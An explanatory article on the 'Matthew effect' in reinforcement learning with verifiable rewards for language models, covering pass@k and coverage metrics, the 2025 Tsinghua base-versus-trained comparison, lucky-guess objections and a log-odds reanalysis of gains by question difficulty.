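# The "Matthew effect" in reinforcement learning for language models: why gains concentrate on questions the model can already solve

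## How reinforcement learning on checked answers works and how its gains are measured

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to a question, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. Developers use RLVR to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples.

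Reinforcement learning on checked answers raises average scores, often by a wide margin. But in many experiments, most of the rise comes from questions the model already answered correctly some of the time, while questions it almost never answered correctly improve little or get worse. Some researchers call this pattern the Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer. Whether an experiment shows it depends partly on what the experimenters measure, because a model's average score can rise while the number of questions it answers correctly at least once in repeated attempts falls.

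### One training step

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. It produces an answer by drawing tokens one at a time from those probabilities, so it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, sets the initial probabilities. In research on RLVR, the "base model" is the model before the reinforcement learning under study, whether or not its developers have fine-tuned it after pretraining.

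*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one large training run. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model that had only been pretrained, and trained it to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. At each step the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers, called rollouts, to each, for a total of 512. For mathematics, the model had to put its final result in a fixed place, such as a box, and a program compared it with the known solution. For programming tasks, a compiler ran the code against prepared tests. The model also earned a reward for using the required format. The reward for correctness did not depend on the reasoning, so a correct final number earned the same reward even if the derivation was faulty.

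DeepSeek used these marks to update the model with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO gives each rollout a weight, or advantage, equal to its score minus the average score of the group of rollouts for the same question, divided by the spread of scores within that group. The update makes the tokens in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Other terms limit how far the model can move in a single update and how far it can drift from a reference copy. DeepSeek ran 10,400 updates, using about 5.3 million rollouts. Over the run, the model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

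The model learns only from its own answers, not from human solutions, and the comparison within the group needs at least one right answer and one wrong one. If every rollout for a question is wrong, all of them score exactly the average and the question has no influence on the update, as Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*. The base model must therefore already be fairly good at guessing. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati gave a rough figure for this in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, saying that training can make the correct answer the model's most probable one if it is already among the 15 most probable.

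RLVR depends on the model happening to produce correct answers. This sets it apart from the older practice of training on human feedback, in which people compare answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, identifies estimating quality from noisy judgments as the main difficulty of the older method. A program that checks answers is much less noisy, but correct answers may be rare, so the difficulty becomes finding any to reward.

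### Success rate, accuracy, pass@k and coverage

A question's success rate, *p*, is the probability that one sampled answer is correct. Accuracy, also called pass@1, is the average success rate over a set of questions.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. A single answer is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent answers are all wrong with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so for one question

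pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Researchers average pass@k over a set of questions. For a single question, pass@k rises very steeply with the success rate *p* when *p* is low, and then hardly at all. With 256 samples, a question with *p* = 0.01 has a pass@k of 0.92, and raising *p* from 0.5 to 1 adds practically nothing.

Coverage, which Kim and colleagues call "capability", is the share of questions that a model solves at least once in many samples. Pass@k at large *k* measures it, and the choice of *k* is a convention. A language model gives every possible string of tokens some probability above zero, so with unlimited samples it would eventually solve every question. Kim and colleagues therefore count a question as within a model's reach only if the model's success rate on it exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.001 and 0.01.

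Nobody can observe *p* directly, and the obvious way of estimating pass@k, which is to measure the share of correct answers and put it into the formula, gives results that are too low on average. Suppose that *p* is 0.5 and an experimenter draws two answers to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 0.75. The draw contains no, one or two correct answers with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The formula then returns 0, 0.75 or 1, which averages out at 0.625. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI gave the standard remedy in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The experimenter draws *n* answers, where *n* is at least *k*, counts the *c* correct ones, and computes the share of all possible selections of *k* answers that include a correct one:

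1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) names two conditions for a sound result: the answers must be independent draws for the same prompt, and *n* must be reasonably large relative to *k*.

Studies of RLVR do not always meet the second condition, since samples cost money. Kim and colleagues drew 256 answers per question and computed pass@256 from those same answers, so each question counts as either 0 or 1. The average over several hundred questions is still sound, but the result for any single question is less reliable. They calculate that if none of the 256 answers to a question is correct, the model's success rate on it is below about 0.012 with 95% confidence, so the model may still be able to solve it.

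### Difficulty depends on the model and the number of samples

Researchers usually define a question's difficulty by the model's success rate on it. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026), for instance, defines difficulty as 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's success rate before training. An easy question has a high success rate, a hard question has a low rate that is still above zero, and an unsolved question has no correct answers among those sampled.

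All of these labels depend on the model as well as the question. A problem that is hard for a model with three billion parameters may be easy for a larger one. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a toy image-classification experiment in which they made some classes hard for a network simply by making them rare in its pretraining data.

Whether a question counts as unsolved also depends on the number of samples. A question with *p* = 0.02 yields no correct answer in 8 samples about 85% of the time, so an experimenter who draws only 8 would usually call it unsolved. With 256 samples, this happens less than 1% of the time, and the question counts as hard instead. Chance can also look like progress. If *p* is 0.005, a run of 256 samples finds no correct answer about 28% of the time, but a second run on the same untrained model has a 72% chance of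 finding one. A claim that training solved such a question therefore needs a comparison with fresh samples from the base model.

### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

Accuracy can rise while pass@256 falls, as an example with two questions shows. Before training, a base model solves question A with *p* = 0.40 and question B with *p* = 0.02. After training, the rates are 0.90 and 0.001. Mean accuracy rises from 0.21 to 0.45, but mean pass@256 falls from about 0.997 to about 0.61. The model was already almost certain to solve A within 256 attempts, so improving on A barely changes pass@256, while its chance of solving B within 256 attempts drops from about 0.99 to about 0.23.

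| Samples per question (*k*) | Mean pass@k before training | Mean pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.61 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The trained model is ahead with up to four samples and behind with five or more. It is the better choice for a person who asks once and takes the answer, but a programmer who can run a test suite on 256 candidate programs would do better with the model from before training. Training made correct answers to B twenty times rarer but did not eliminate them, so the gap nearly closes with enough samples, as the last row shows.

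Kim and colleagues constructed a similar case with three questions. A model with success rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.003 has higher accuracy than one with 0.5 on all three (0.60 versus 0.50), but lower pass@256 (about 0.85 versus 1).

Crossing curves like these are the usual evidence in the debate over what RLVR adds. Matrenok and colleagues read gains that shrink as *k* grows as a sign that the model has concentrated on solutions it already had, and gains that persist at large *k* as a sign of broader coverage. They add that neither pattern proves that the model has found a new way of reasoning. Pass@k counts correct final answers, so a rise at large *k* may only mean that the model now uses a rare method more often.

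### Three claims under one name

The Matthew effect is present when questions with higher initial success rates gain more from training, in percentage points, than questions with low ones. To test for it, an experimenter groups questions by the base model's success rate and compares how much each group's rate changes after training. The largest gains must fall somewhere below the highest initial rates, because a question that starts at 0.95 can gain only five points.

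Measuring gains in percentage points can also make large improvements on hard questions look small. A rise in success rate from 0.001 to 0.01 is less than one point, but it is a tenfold increase and lifts the question's pass@256 from 0.23 to 0.92. Matrenok and colleagues observe that moving a hard question from near zero to 0.1 raises the standard training objective as much as moving an easy one from 0.9 to 1, which is often much easier to achieve. They also say that improving the hard question requires entirely new reasoning strategies. That seems too strong for hard questions as defined here, because a model with a success rate of 0.01 already answers correctly about once in a hundred attempts.

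Discussions of the effect often run together three claims:

1. Easy questions gain most.
2. Hard questions gain nothing.
3. Hard questions get worse.

Suppose that training raises the success rate on an easy question, A, from 0.40 to 0.90, while the rate on a hard question, B, starts at 0.02. Mean accuracy ends at 0.475 if B improves to 0.05, 0.46 if B stays at 0.02, and 0.45 if B falls to 0.001. These averages are nearly the same, but mean pass@16 differs clearly. It starts at 0.64 and ends at 0.78 if B improves, 0.64 if B stays the same, and 0.51 if B declines.

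The claims also need different explanations. A lack of correct rollouts is enough to explain why a hard question fails to improve, since the question then contributes nothing to the updates. It does not explain a decline, because something else has to push the success rate down. An average over a group of hard questions can hide gains on some questions and drops to zero on others.

### Where the name comes from, and its rivals

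The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "Matthew effect" to describe how scientists receive credit. Merton (1968), in *The Matthew effect in science*, drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly remarked that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. He took the name from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, which says that "unto every one that hath shall be given", while from him that has not, even what he has shall be taken away. Merton's own definition is milder, referring to "withholding" recognition from scientists who have yet to make their mark. From the start, the term could therefore mean either gaining nothing or losing something. That ambiguity remained when Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, applied the term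 to a model trained on its own correct answers.

Other names for the pattern imply further claims about it. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) uses "winner-take-all", a term borrowed from earlier work on reinforcement learning, to mean that training reinforces questions with a high initial success rate and suppresses those with a low one. The name therefore includes the claim that the model gets worse at hard questions. The 2026 paper by Nguyen and colleagues uses "primacy bias", which refers to a supposed cause, that the model relies too heavily on what it learned first, in pretraining. For mixed training data, that paper reports marginal gains on hard problems, which is compatible with the first claim but not with the other two.

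"Sharpening" is the most common of these names and the least precise. Matrenok and colleagues use it for any concentration of probability on solutions that are already readily available to the model. This improves the model's first attempt but often narrows the range of problems it can solve when given many attempts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this on individual questions. GRPO training of a small, 360-million-parameter model for 50 passes over a set of grade-school mathematics problems drove its success rates on individual questions towards either 0 or 1.

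*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) uses "sharpening" more narrowly, for a procedure that makes a model's most likely answers even more likely without checking whether they are correct. Suppose a model has only two possible answers to a question, and sharpening squares their probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If the correct answer starts at 0.6, it rises to 0.69, but if it starts at 0.4, it falls to 0.31. RLVR, by contrast, can make a correct answer more likely even when a wrong one is more common.

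Mittal and colleagues trained the same models in two ways, either on correctness or only to make their most likely answers even more likely. On a test of 500 mathematics problems, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on correctness finished with an accuracy of 66.9%. The version trained the other way reached 63.5% when the researchers stopped it early, but fell to 19.6% when they let training continue, partly because the most likely answers tend to be very short. Making a model more confident can therefore produce much of the gain in accuracy on such problems, but in this experiment the gain was stable only when the model was trained on correctness.

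## The 2025 Tsinghua comparison: higher accuracy, lower coverage

In April 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University compared a range of RLVR models with their base models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2025). The trained models did better with one attempt per question, but the base models solved more questions when given many attempts. The researchers concluded that current RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, while narrowing the range of questions it can solve. Later work has found the same reversal in other models, although the base models' advantage is often small and sometimes hard to tell from chance. There is less evidence for the stronger claim that all of the trained model's reasoning was already present in the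 base model.

### Models, tests and sampling

Most of the mathematics models came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection trained from purely pretrained models with GRPO on grade-school and competition problems, with a reward only for correct answers. The code and vision models started from fine-tuned models, because RLVR on purely pretrained models tends to be unstable in those fields.

| Field | Base model | RLVR training | Tests |
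|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | SimpleRL-Zoo | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-32B | Oat-Zero, DAPO | AIME 2024 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | Code-R1 | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Code | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench |
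| Vision | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EasyR1 | MathVista, MathVision |

Yue and colleagues gave the base and trained models the same prompt, without worked examples. This probably put the base models at a disadvantage, because they often format their replies badly without examples. Both kinds of model sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens somewhat more likely, and most could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer. The team drew 128 answers per question on most of the mathematics tests and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have only a few dozen questions each.

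### The curves cross

On all the mathematics tests, the trained models led at small *k*, but the base models overtook them as *k* grew, usually after tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128. On AIME 2024, the Oat-Zero and DAPO models led by up to nearly 30 points at small *k* and still fell behind. The code and vision models showed the same pattern.

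*DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO, had reported a narrower version of this result in February 2024, for one instruction-tuned model with seven billion parameters on two mathematics tests. Training improved the model's score when the most common of *K* answers counted as its final answer, but did not improve pass@k. The DeepSeek team concluded that training had promoted correct answers from among the model's top candidates without adding to its "fundamental capabilities". They suspected that their set-up was partly responsible, since they had reused questions from the earlier fine-tuning and sampled answers with a basic method. The majority-voting result means that a user who cannot check answers, and so chooses the most common one, is better off with the trained model.

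Others have since found the same crossing. In *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026), a GRPO-trained model scored higher than its base model on GSM8K with 8 samples (78.7% vs. 63.8%) but lower with 128 (88.4% vs. 91.4%). Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the newer Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B and most often found higher accuracy but lower pass@1024, especially in mathematics. One exception was BoxNet, a task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, where training on mathematics raised the model's accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

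Separate error bars at each *k* cannot show whether two such curves really cross, because the values at neighbouring *k* come from the same answers. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, devised a test that requires statistical evidence of both an early lead and a later loss, and applied it to the four SimpleRL-Zoo models on 1,000 questions. All four curves crossed visibly, but only the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model passed the test, and its result was no longer significant after correcting for testing several models at once. At 128 samples the three Qwen models trailed their base models by 1.7 to 2.5 points. Yang used different questions and a shorter limit on answer length, so this does not overturn the 9-point gap on Minerva. But if 1,000 questions are too few to confirm a two-point loss, so are the 30 questions of AIME 2024.

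The limit on length matters because an answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong, and base models run out more often. Yang compared DeepScaleR, a small RLVR model, with its base model under three limits. At 8,000 tokens, where 31% of the base model's answers and 12% of the trained model's were cut short, the curves did not cross. They crossed at 16,000 and 32,000, but only the crossing at 32,000 was statistically supported. With the longest limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model, while two with seven billion showed no statistically supported loss. Yang also trained a small model with four variants of GRPO, and all four fell behind the base model at around 200 samples and were still behind at 4,096. RLVR therefore reduces coverage in some models, but not always.

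### Accuracy and coverage during training

To follow the change over time, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and held back another 821 for testing. All figures in the table are percentages.

| GRPO steps | Accuracy, training questions | Pass@256, training questions | Accuracy, held-out questions | Pass@256, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
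| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The paper reports that accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell, but this describes only steps 150 to 450 of the run. Most of the improvement on held-out questions came in the first 150 steps, when coverage fell by less than one point. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose by 16.4 points on the training questions but only 3.2 on the held-out ones. Coverage of the held-out questions fell by another 4.4 points, or about 36 questions, so most of the loss came while the model was mainly improving on the questions it trained on.

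The researchers compared six algorithms: GRPO, PPO, RLOO, ReMax, Reinforce++ and DAPO. They measured how far each trained model's accuracy fell short of the base model's pass@256, which they treated as an upper bound on what training could achieve. On the held-out Omni-MATH questions, the gap was above 40 points for all six, which they took to mean that current algorithms leave most of the base model's potential unused. The gap was much smaller, 21 to 23 points, on MATH500, a set of easier competition problems. On that test, all six trained models also had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model, so the base model's score is not a strict upper bound.

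Three changes to the set-up failed to remove the crossing:

- **More rollouts.** Raising the number of rollouts per question from 8 to 32 improved pass@128 slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. This run stopped after 220 steps, before its accuracy had levelled off.
- **A KL penalty.** A small penalty for drifting away from the base model left accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much lower, although one might expect such a penalty to protect coverage.
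- **Matched entropy.** RLVR usually lowers a model's entropy, meaning that its next-token probabilities become more concentrated. The researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lost randomness explains only part of the decline.

They left open whether much more training would eventually overtake the base model, which some later and longer runs did on certain tasks.

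### Whether the base model already had the solutions

Yue and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that RLVR adds no new reasoning. The first is a histogram of Qwen2.5-7B's success rates on Minerva questions. After training, more questions had rates near 1, fewer had low rates such as 0.1 or 0.2, and more had a rate of exactly 0. The average rose because the model became more reliable on questions it could already solve. However, the histogram does not show how the success rate of each question changed. Tracing that requires sorting the questions by their success rate before training.

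They then list the questions that each model solved at least once. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 questions and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, all four differences would be losses one time in sixteen. In a sample of LiveCodeBench problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

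The last piece of evidence uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For an answer of *T* tokens it is

exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *P*(token | question and preceding tokens)),

so a low value means that the model finds the text easy to predict. The researchers took two AIME 2024 problems and sampled 16 answers to each from the base model and 16 from the trained one. By the base model's own probabilities, the trained model's answers had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's answers. They inferred that the base model was quite likely to write such answers itself.

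Two problems are a small sample, and perplexity can obscure the step that matters because it averages over every token. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens and the base model gives each a probability of 0.8, except for one crucial token with a probability of one in a million. The base model would almost never produce that token, but its low probability raises the answer's perplexity only from 1.25 to 1.27.

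Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions and used a language model to group the answers by method. The trained Qwen3 model used an average of 2.66 methods per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. But 12.7% of its answers used a method that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a binary search. This shows that training can turn a rare or absent method into the usual one. It does not prove that the method was new, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples.

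For contrast, Yue and colleagues tested a distilled model, which had been fine-tuned on answers from the stronger DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k was well above its base model's at every k tested. They took this as a sign that a model can learn reasoning patterns from a stronger teacher that it does not learn through RLVR.

### Lucky guesses

The most common objection to the comparison is that a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 12% chance of solving a given question within 128 attempts and a 64% chance within 1,024. Language models do not guess evenly, but one that spreads its wrong answers widely will reach the right one by chance more often than one that repeats the same mistake. Some of the base model's lead at large *k* could therefore be luck.

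*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) uses this point to explain its results. On AIME 2025, the gain from reinforcement learning shrank from 8.3 points with 8 samples to 1.2 points with 128, which the paper attributes to the small range of possible answers. On LiveCodeBench, where a program has to pass a set of tests, the gain was still 5 points with 128 samples.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the solutions to the hardest questions by hand. Among GSM8K questions that each model solved less than 5% of the time, the base model produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed questions that the model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. Of the hard questions that remained, the base model solved seven, five of them with at least one sound derivation and one with a derivation too sketchy to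 judge. The trained model solved six, four of them with at least one sound derivation. Luck therefore does not explain all of the base model's coverage, but the difference between five and four is too small to show which model can solve more of the hardest problems by sound reasoning.

Code and formal theorem proving provide more useful evidence here, because guessing rarely works in either. Yue and colleagues point out that the curves also crossed on code. In formal theorem proving, *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found that GRPO raised pass@k substantially up to 16 samples and by less beyond that. Lucky final answers cannot explain why the gain shrank, because a program checks every step of a proof.

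Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, tried to remove lucky guesses from the metric. Their CoT-Pass@K, named after the "chain of thought" a model writes before its answer, counts an answer only if the final result is correct and a second language model approves the reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the DAPO model trained from it. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one, as before. Under the stricter metric, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every *K* up to 1,024. The difference was slight on MATH500 and AMC 2023, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attributed the Minerva result to a mismatch with the training data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

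They also give a theoretical reason why rewarding only the answer should improve reasoning. If sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, GRPO gives sound reasoning a positive advantage on average. They acknowledge that this condition can fail, in which case training reinforces a faulty shortcut that happens to work.

The empirical result depends on the judge, which is poor at spotting errors. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) damaged 720 correct solutions in controlled ways. The judge that Wen and colleagues had used approved 90% of the intact solutions and 92% of those with a wrong number inserted in the middle. When only the final answer was wrong, it still approved 71%. Two larger judges caught most of the wrong final answers but also missed the errors in the middle. The metric also makes little difference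 for newer models. The gap between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 averaged 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 points for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The judges do reject many of Qwen2.5's correct answers, so those answers may be flawed in some way, but CoT-Pass@K cannot establish that the difference lies in the reasoning.

### What a large number of samples measures

A separate objection is that pass@k at large *k* would be a poor measure of capability even if nobody guessed. *Beyond Pass@k* proposes to count only questions that a model solves with at least a minimum success rate, τ, and calls the resulting share Cover@τ. It also shows that pass@k is a weighted average of this share over all thresholds:

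pass@k = ∫₀¹ *k*(1 − τ)^(*k*−1) Cover@τ dτ.

At *k* = 256, 90% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.9%, so pass@256 depends almost entirely on whether a model solves questions even a tiny fraction of the time. On a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers, a Qwen2.5 base model scored 100% on pass@8192. On a harder version, the base model was well ahead of the trained models at large *k*, but its score dropped sharply when a question counted as solved only if at least 2.5% of the model's sampled answers were correct.

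A minimum success rate hides progress below the threshold. With τ = 0.2, a model that improves from 1% to 10% on a hard question gets no credit. The right threshold depends on the use. A solution that appears once in 200 attempts is useful to someone with an automatic checker, or in a further round of RLVR, but not to someone who reads a single answer. Yue and colleagues concede that an astronomically large *k* would make the comparison meaningless, but reply that 128 to 1,024 samples are within practical budgets. This is a good reason to use coverage to measure what repeated sampling can deliver, but coverage is still an incomplete measure of capability.

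Competition problems and short programs may not reveal the gains that training can produce on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter tasks raises the success rate per step to 95%, the trained model completes the long task 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but no practical number of samples would be likely to include a complete solution.

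### What an average curve hides

A pass@k curve shows only the net of gains and losses across questions. A fall of two points could mean that the model lost 2% of the questions and gained none, or lost 10% and gained 8%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual questions through training. Some questions that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, though chance must account for some of these. Losses on other questions increasingly offset the gains.

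Zhou (2026) argues in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that the losses fall mainly on questions that the base model solves less than 10% of the time but can often solve within 256 attempts. Questions with the same initial success rate can still have different results after training. Yang found two AIME 2024 problems that the same base model had each solved in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one 105 times and the other not at all, and the same contrast appeared in each half of the attempts.

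In Yang's data, accuracy on hard questions improved on average. The drop in coverage at large *k* came from the 2% to 3% of questions that the base model sometimes solved and the trained model never did. On those questions, the trained model nearly always finished its answer in the proper format but kept reaching the same wrong result.

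## Gains sorted by initial success rate on the MATH benchmark

Kim and colleagues sorted mathematics problems by how often the base model solved them and compared each group's success rate before and after RLVR. Success rates rose most on questions of medium difficulty and very little on the hardest ones. They also argue that the success rate on the hardest questions fell, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

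### Models and overall results

The experiment used MATH, a set of competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Kim and colleagues drew 256 answers per question from each model, on 7,500 training questions and on the 500 test questions known as MATH500. They studied two models:

- **Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.** The trained version is a public model from the Oat-Zero family. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes the recipe, which uses only questions from levels 3 to 5 and a variant of GRPO called Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO does not divide the advantage by the spread of scores within the group.
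- **Qwen2.5-3B.** Kim and colleagues trained this model themselves with standard GRPO on all 7,500 questions, using 10 rollouts per question. They kept the version from step 150, where test accuracy peaked.

| Model and questions | Accuracy (%) | Majority vote of 256 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, training | 64.0 → 80.9 | 76.8 → 82.1 | 97.2 → 97.1 |
| 1.5B, test | 60.6 → 74.2 | 72.0 → 80.8 | 97.2 → 97.0 |
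| 3B, training | 59.3 → 67.9 | 80.9 → 82.2 | 92.7 → 92.1 |
| 3B, test | 54.9 → 63.6 | 76.5 → 79.5 | 95.8 → 95.8 |

Accuracy rose by about 9 to 17 points while pass@256 hardly changed, but the base models had little coverage left to gain. The smaller one already solved 486 of the 500 test questions at least once, so solving the rest would have raised its pass@256 by only 2.8 points.

### The largest gains are in the middle

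Kim and colleagues grouped the questions by how many of the base model's 256 answers were correct. On the training questions, the average success rate rose by 36.6 points in the group with 65 to 128 correct answers and by 24.7 points in the group with 17 to 64. It rose by 0.6 points in the group with 1 to 4, and by 0.5 points among questions the base model had never solved. Both models showed this pattern. Nguyen and colleagues later also found that most of the improvement on MATH came from easier questions.

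Part of this pattern would appear even if training treated all questions alike, because percentage points understate progress on hard questions. A common alternative is the log-odds of the success rate *p*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which has no floor or ceiling. Adding 1.5 to the log-odds raises a success rate of 0.38 to 0.73, a gain of 35 points, but raises a success rate of 0.01 to only 0.04.

There is a theoretical reason to expect equal shifts on this scale. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analysed an idealised form of RLVR with unlimited rollouts, in which each question's success rate changes independently of the others. It follows the equation

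d*p*/d*t* = (1/β) *p*(1 − *p*) ω(*p*),

where *t* is training time, β sets how strongly the algorithm resists large changes, and ω is the weight that the algorithm gives to a question with success rate *p*. Dividing both sides by *p*(1 − *p*) gives the speed at which the log-odds rise, which is ω(*p*)/β. Dr. GRPO has ω = 1, so every question's log-odds should rise at the same speed. Standard GRPO has ω = 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is largest near 0 and 1, so very hard questions should rise faster than middling ones on this scale.

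Kim and colleagues did not convert their results to log-odds, but we can do so roughly from their published gains by assuming that each question's initial success rate is the midpoint of its bin.

| Correct base answers out of 256 | Success rate before (%) | Gain (points) | Success rate after (%) | Ratio | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65–128 | 37.7 | 36.6 | 74.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 17–64 | 15.8 | 24.7 | 40.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
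| 1–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

The hard questions gained the least on every scale. With a shift of 1.3, they would have gained about 2.5 points instead of 0.6. The midpoints are guesses at each bin's average, but the ranking does not depend on them. If the base model had solved every question in the lowest of these bins exactly once, the shift there would still be only about 0.9, while the shift in the 17–64 bin is at least 1.1 whatever its average.

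The choice of scale exaggerates the Matthew effect in these data but does not create it. The idealised equation leaves out two features of real training that matter for hard questions. A group of rollouts gives no signal if every one is wrong, and training on one question can change the success rate on another.

The table excludes questions that the base model never answered correctly, because the log-odds of a zero success rate are undefined. The smaller model's training set had about 210 of these questions. Their average gain of 0.5 points is little more than one correct answer in 256 attempts, and some of that gain would appear without any training, because some of these questions had scored zero by chance.

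### Whether the hardest questions got worse

Kim and colleagues recorded each test question's bin before and after training. Of the questions that started with 65 to 128 correct answers, 83.3% moved to a higher bin. Of those that started with 1 to 4, 61.1% stayed in the same bin and 16.7% fell to zero. Kim and colleagues interpret these results as a gain on easier problems at the expense of difficult ones.

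But the bin with 1 to 4 correct answers held only 18 questions. Eleven stayed in that bin, three fell to zero, and four moved to a higher bin.

Three is also about as many as chance would produce. Suppose that training changed nothing, and that a question's true success rate is 2 in 256. The probability of no correct answer in a fresh set of 256 is

(1 − 2/256)^256 ≈ 0.13.

A question that the untrained base model solved once has a 0.37 chance of not being solved at all on a second run. The chance is 0.05 for a question solved three times and 0.02 for one solved four times. If the 18 questions were spread evenly over counts of one to four, between two and three of them would fall to zero on a second run. Kim and colleagues do not report a second run of the base model.

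The smaller model must also have gained at least two questions that the base model had never solved. Its pass@256 on the test set fell by only 0.2 points, or one question, even though at least three questions dropped out. Such gains do not always last. On other benchmarks, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* found that some of the questions a model gains early in training drop out again later.

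Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, shows how much of this movement can be due to chance. The study compared 20 public RLVR models with their base models, all of which could already reason at length. It looked at physics problems that one model had failed in all eight attempts and the other had solved. With 24 more attempts per problem, the base models solved 27% of the problems that the trained models had failed eight times, and the trained models solved 23% of those that the base models had failed. Yang therefore subtracts losses from gains before crediting training with any new problems. The net gain was at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

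The best sign of a real loss in Kim and colleagues' data comes from the three-billion-parameter model. Its pass@256 on the training questions fell by 0.6 points, a net loss of about 45 questions out of 7,500. Its pass@256 on the test questions did not change.

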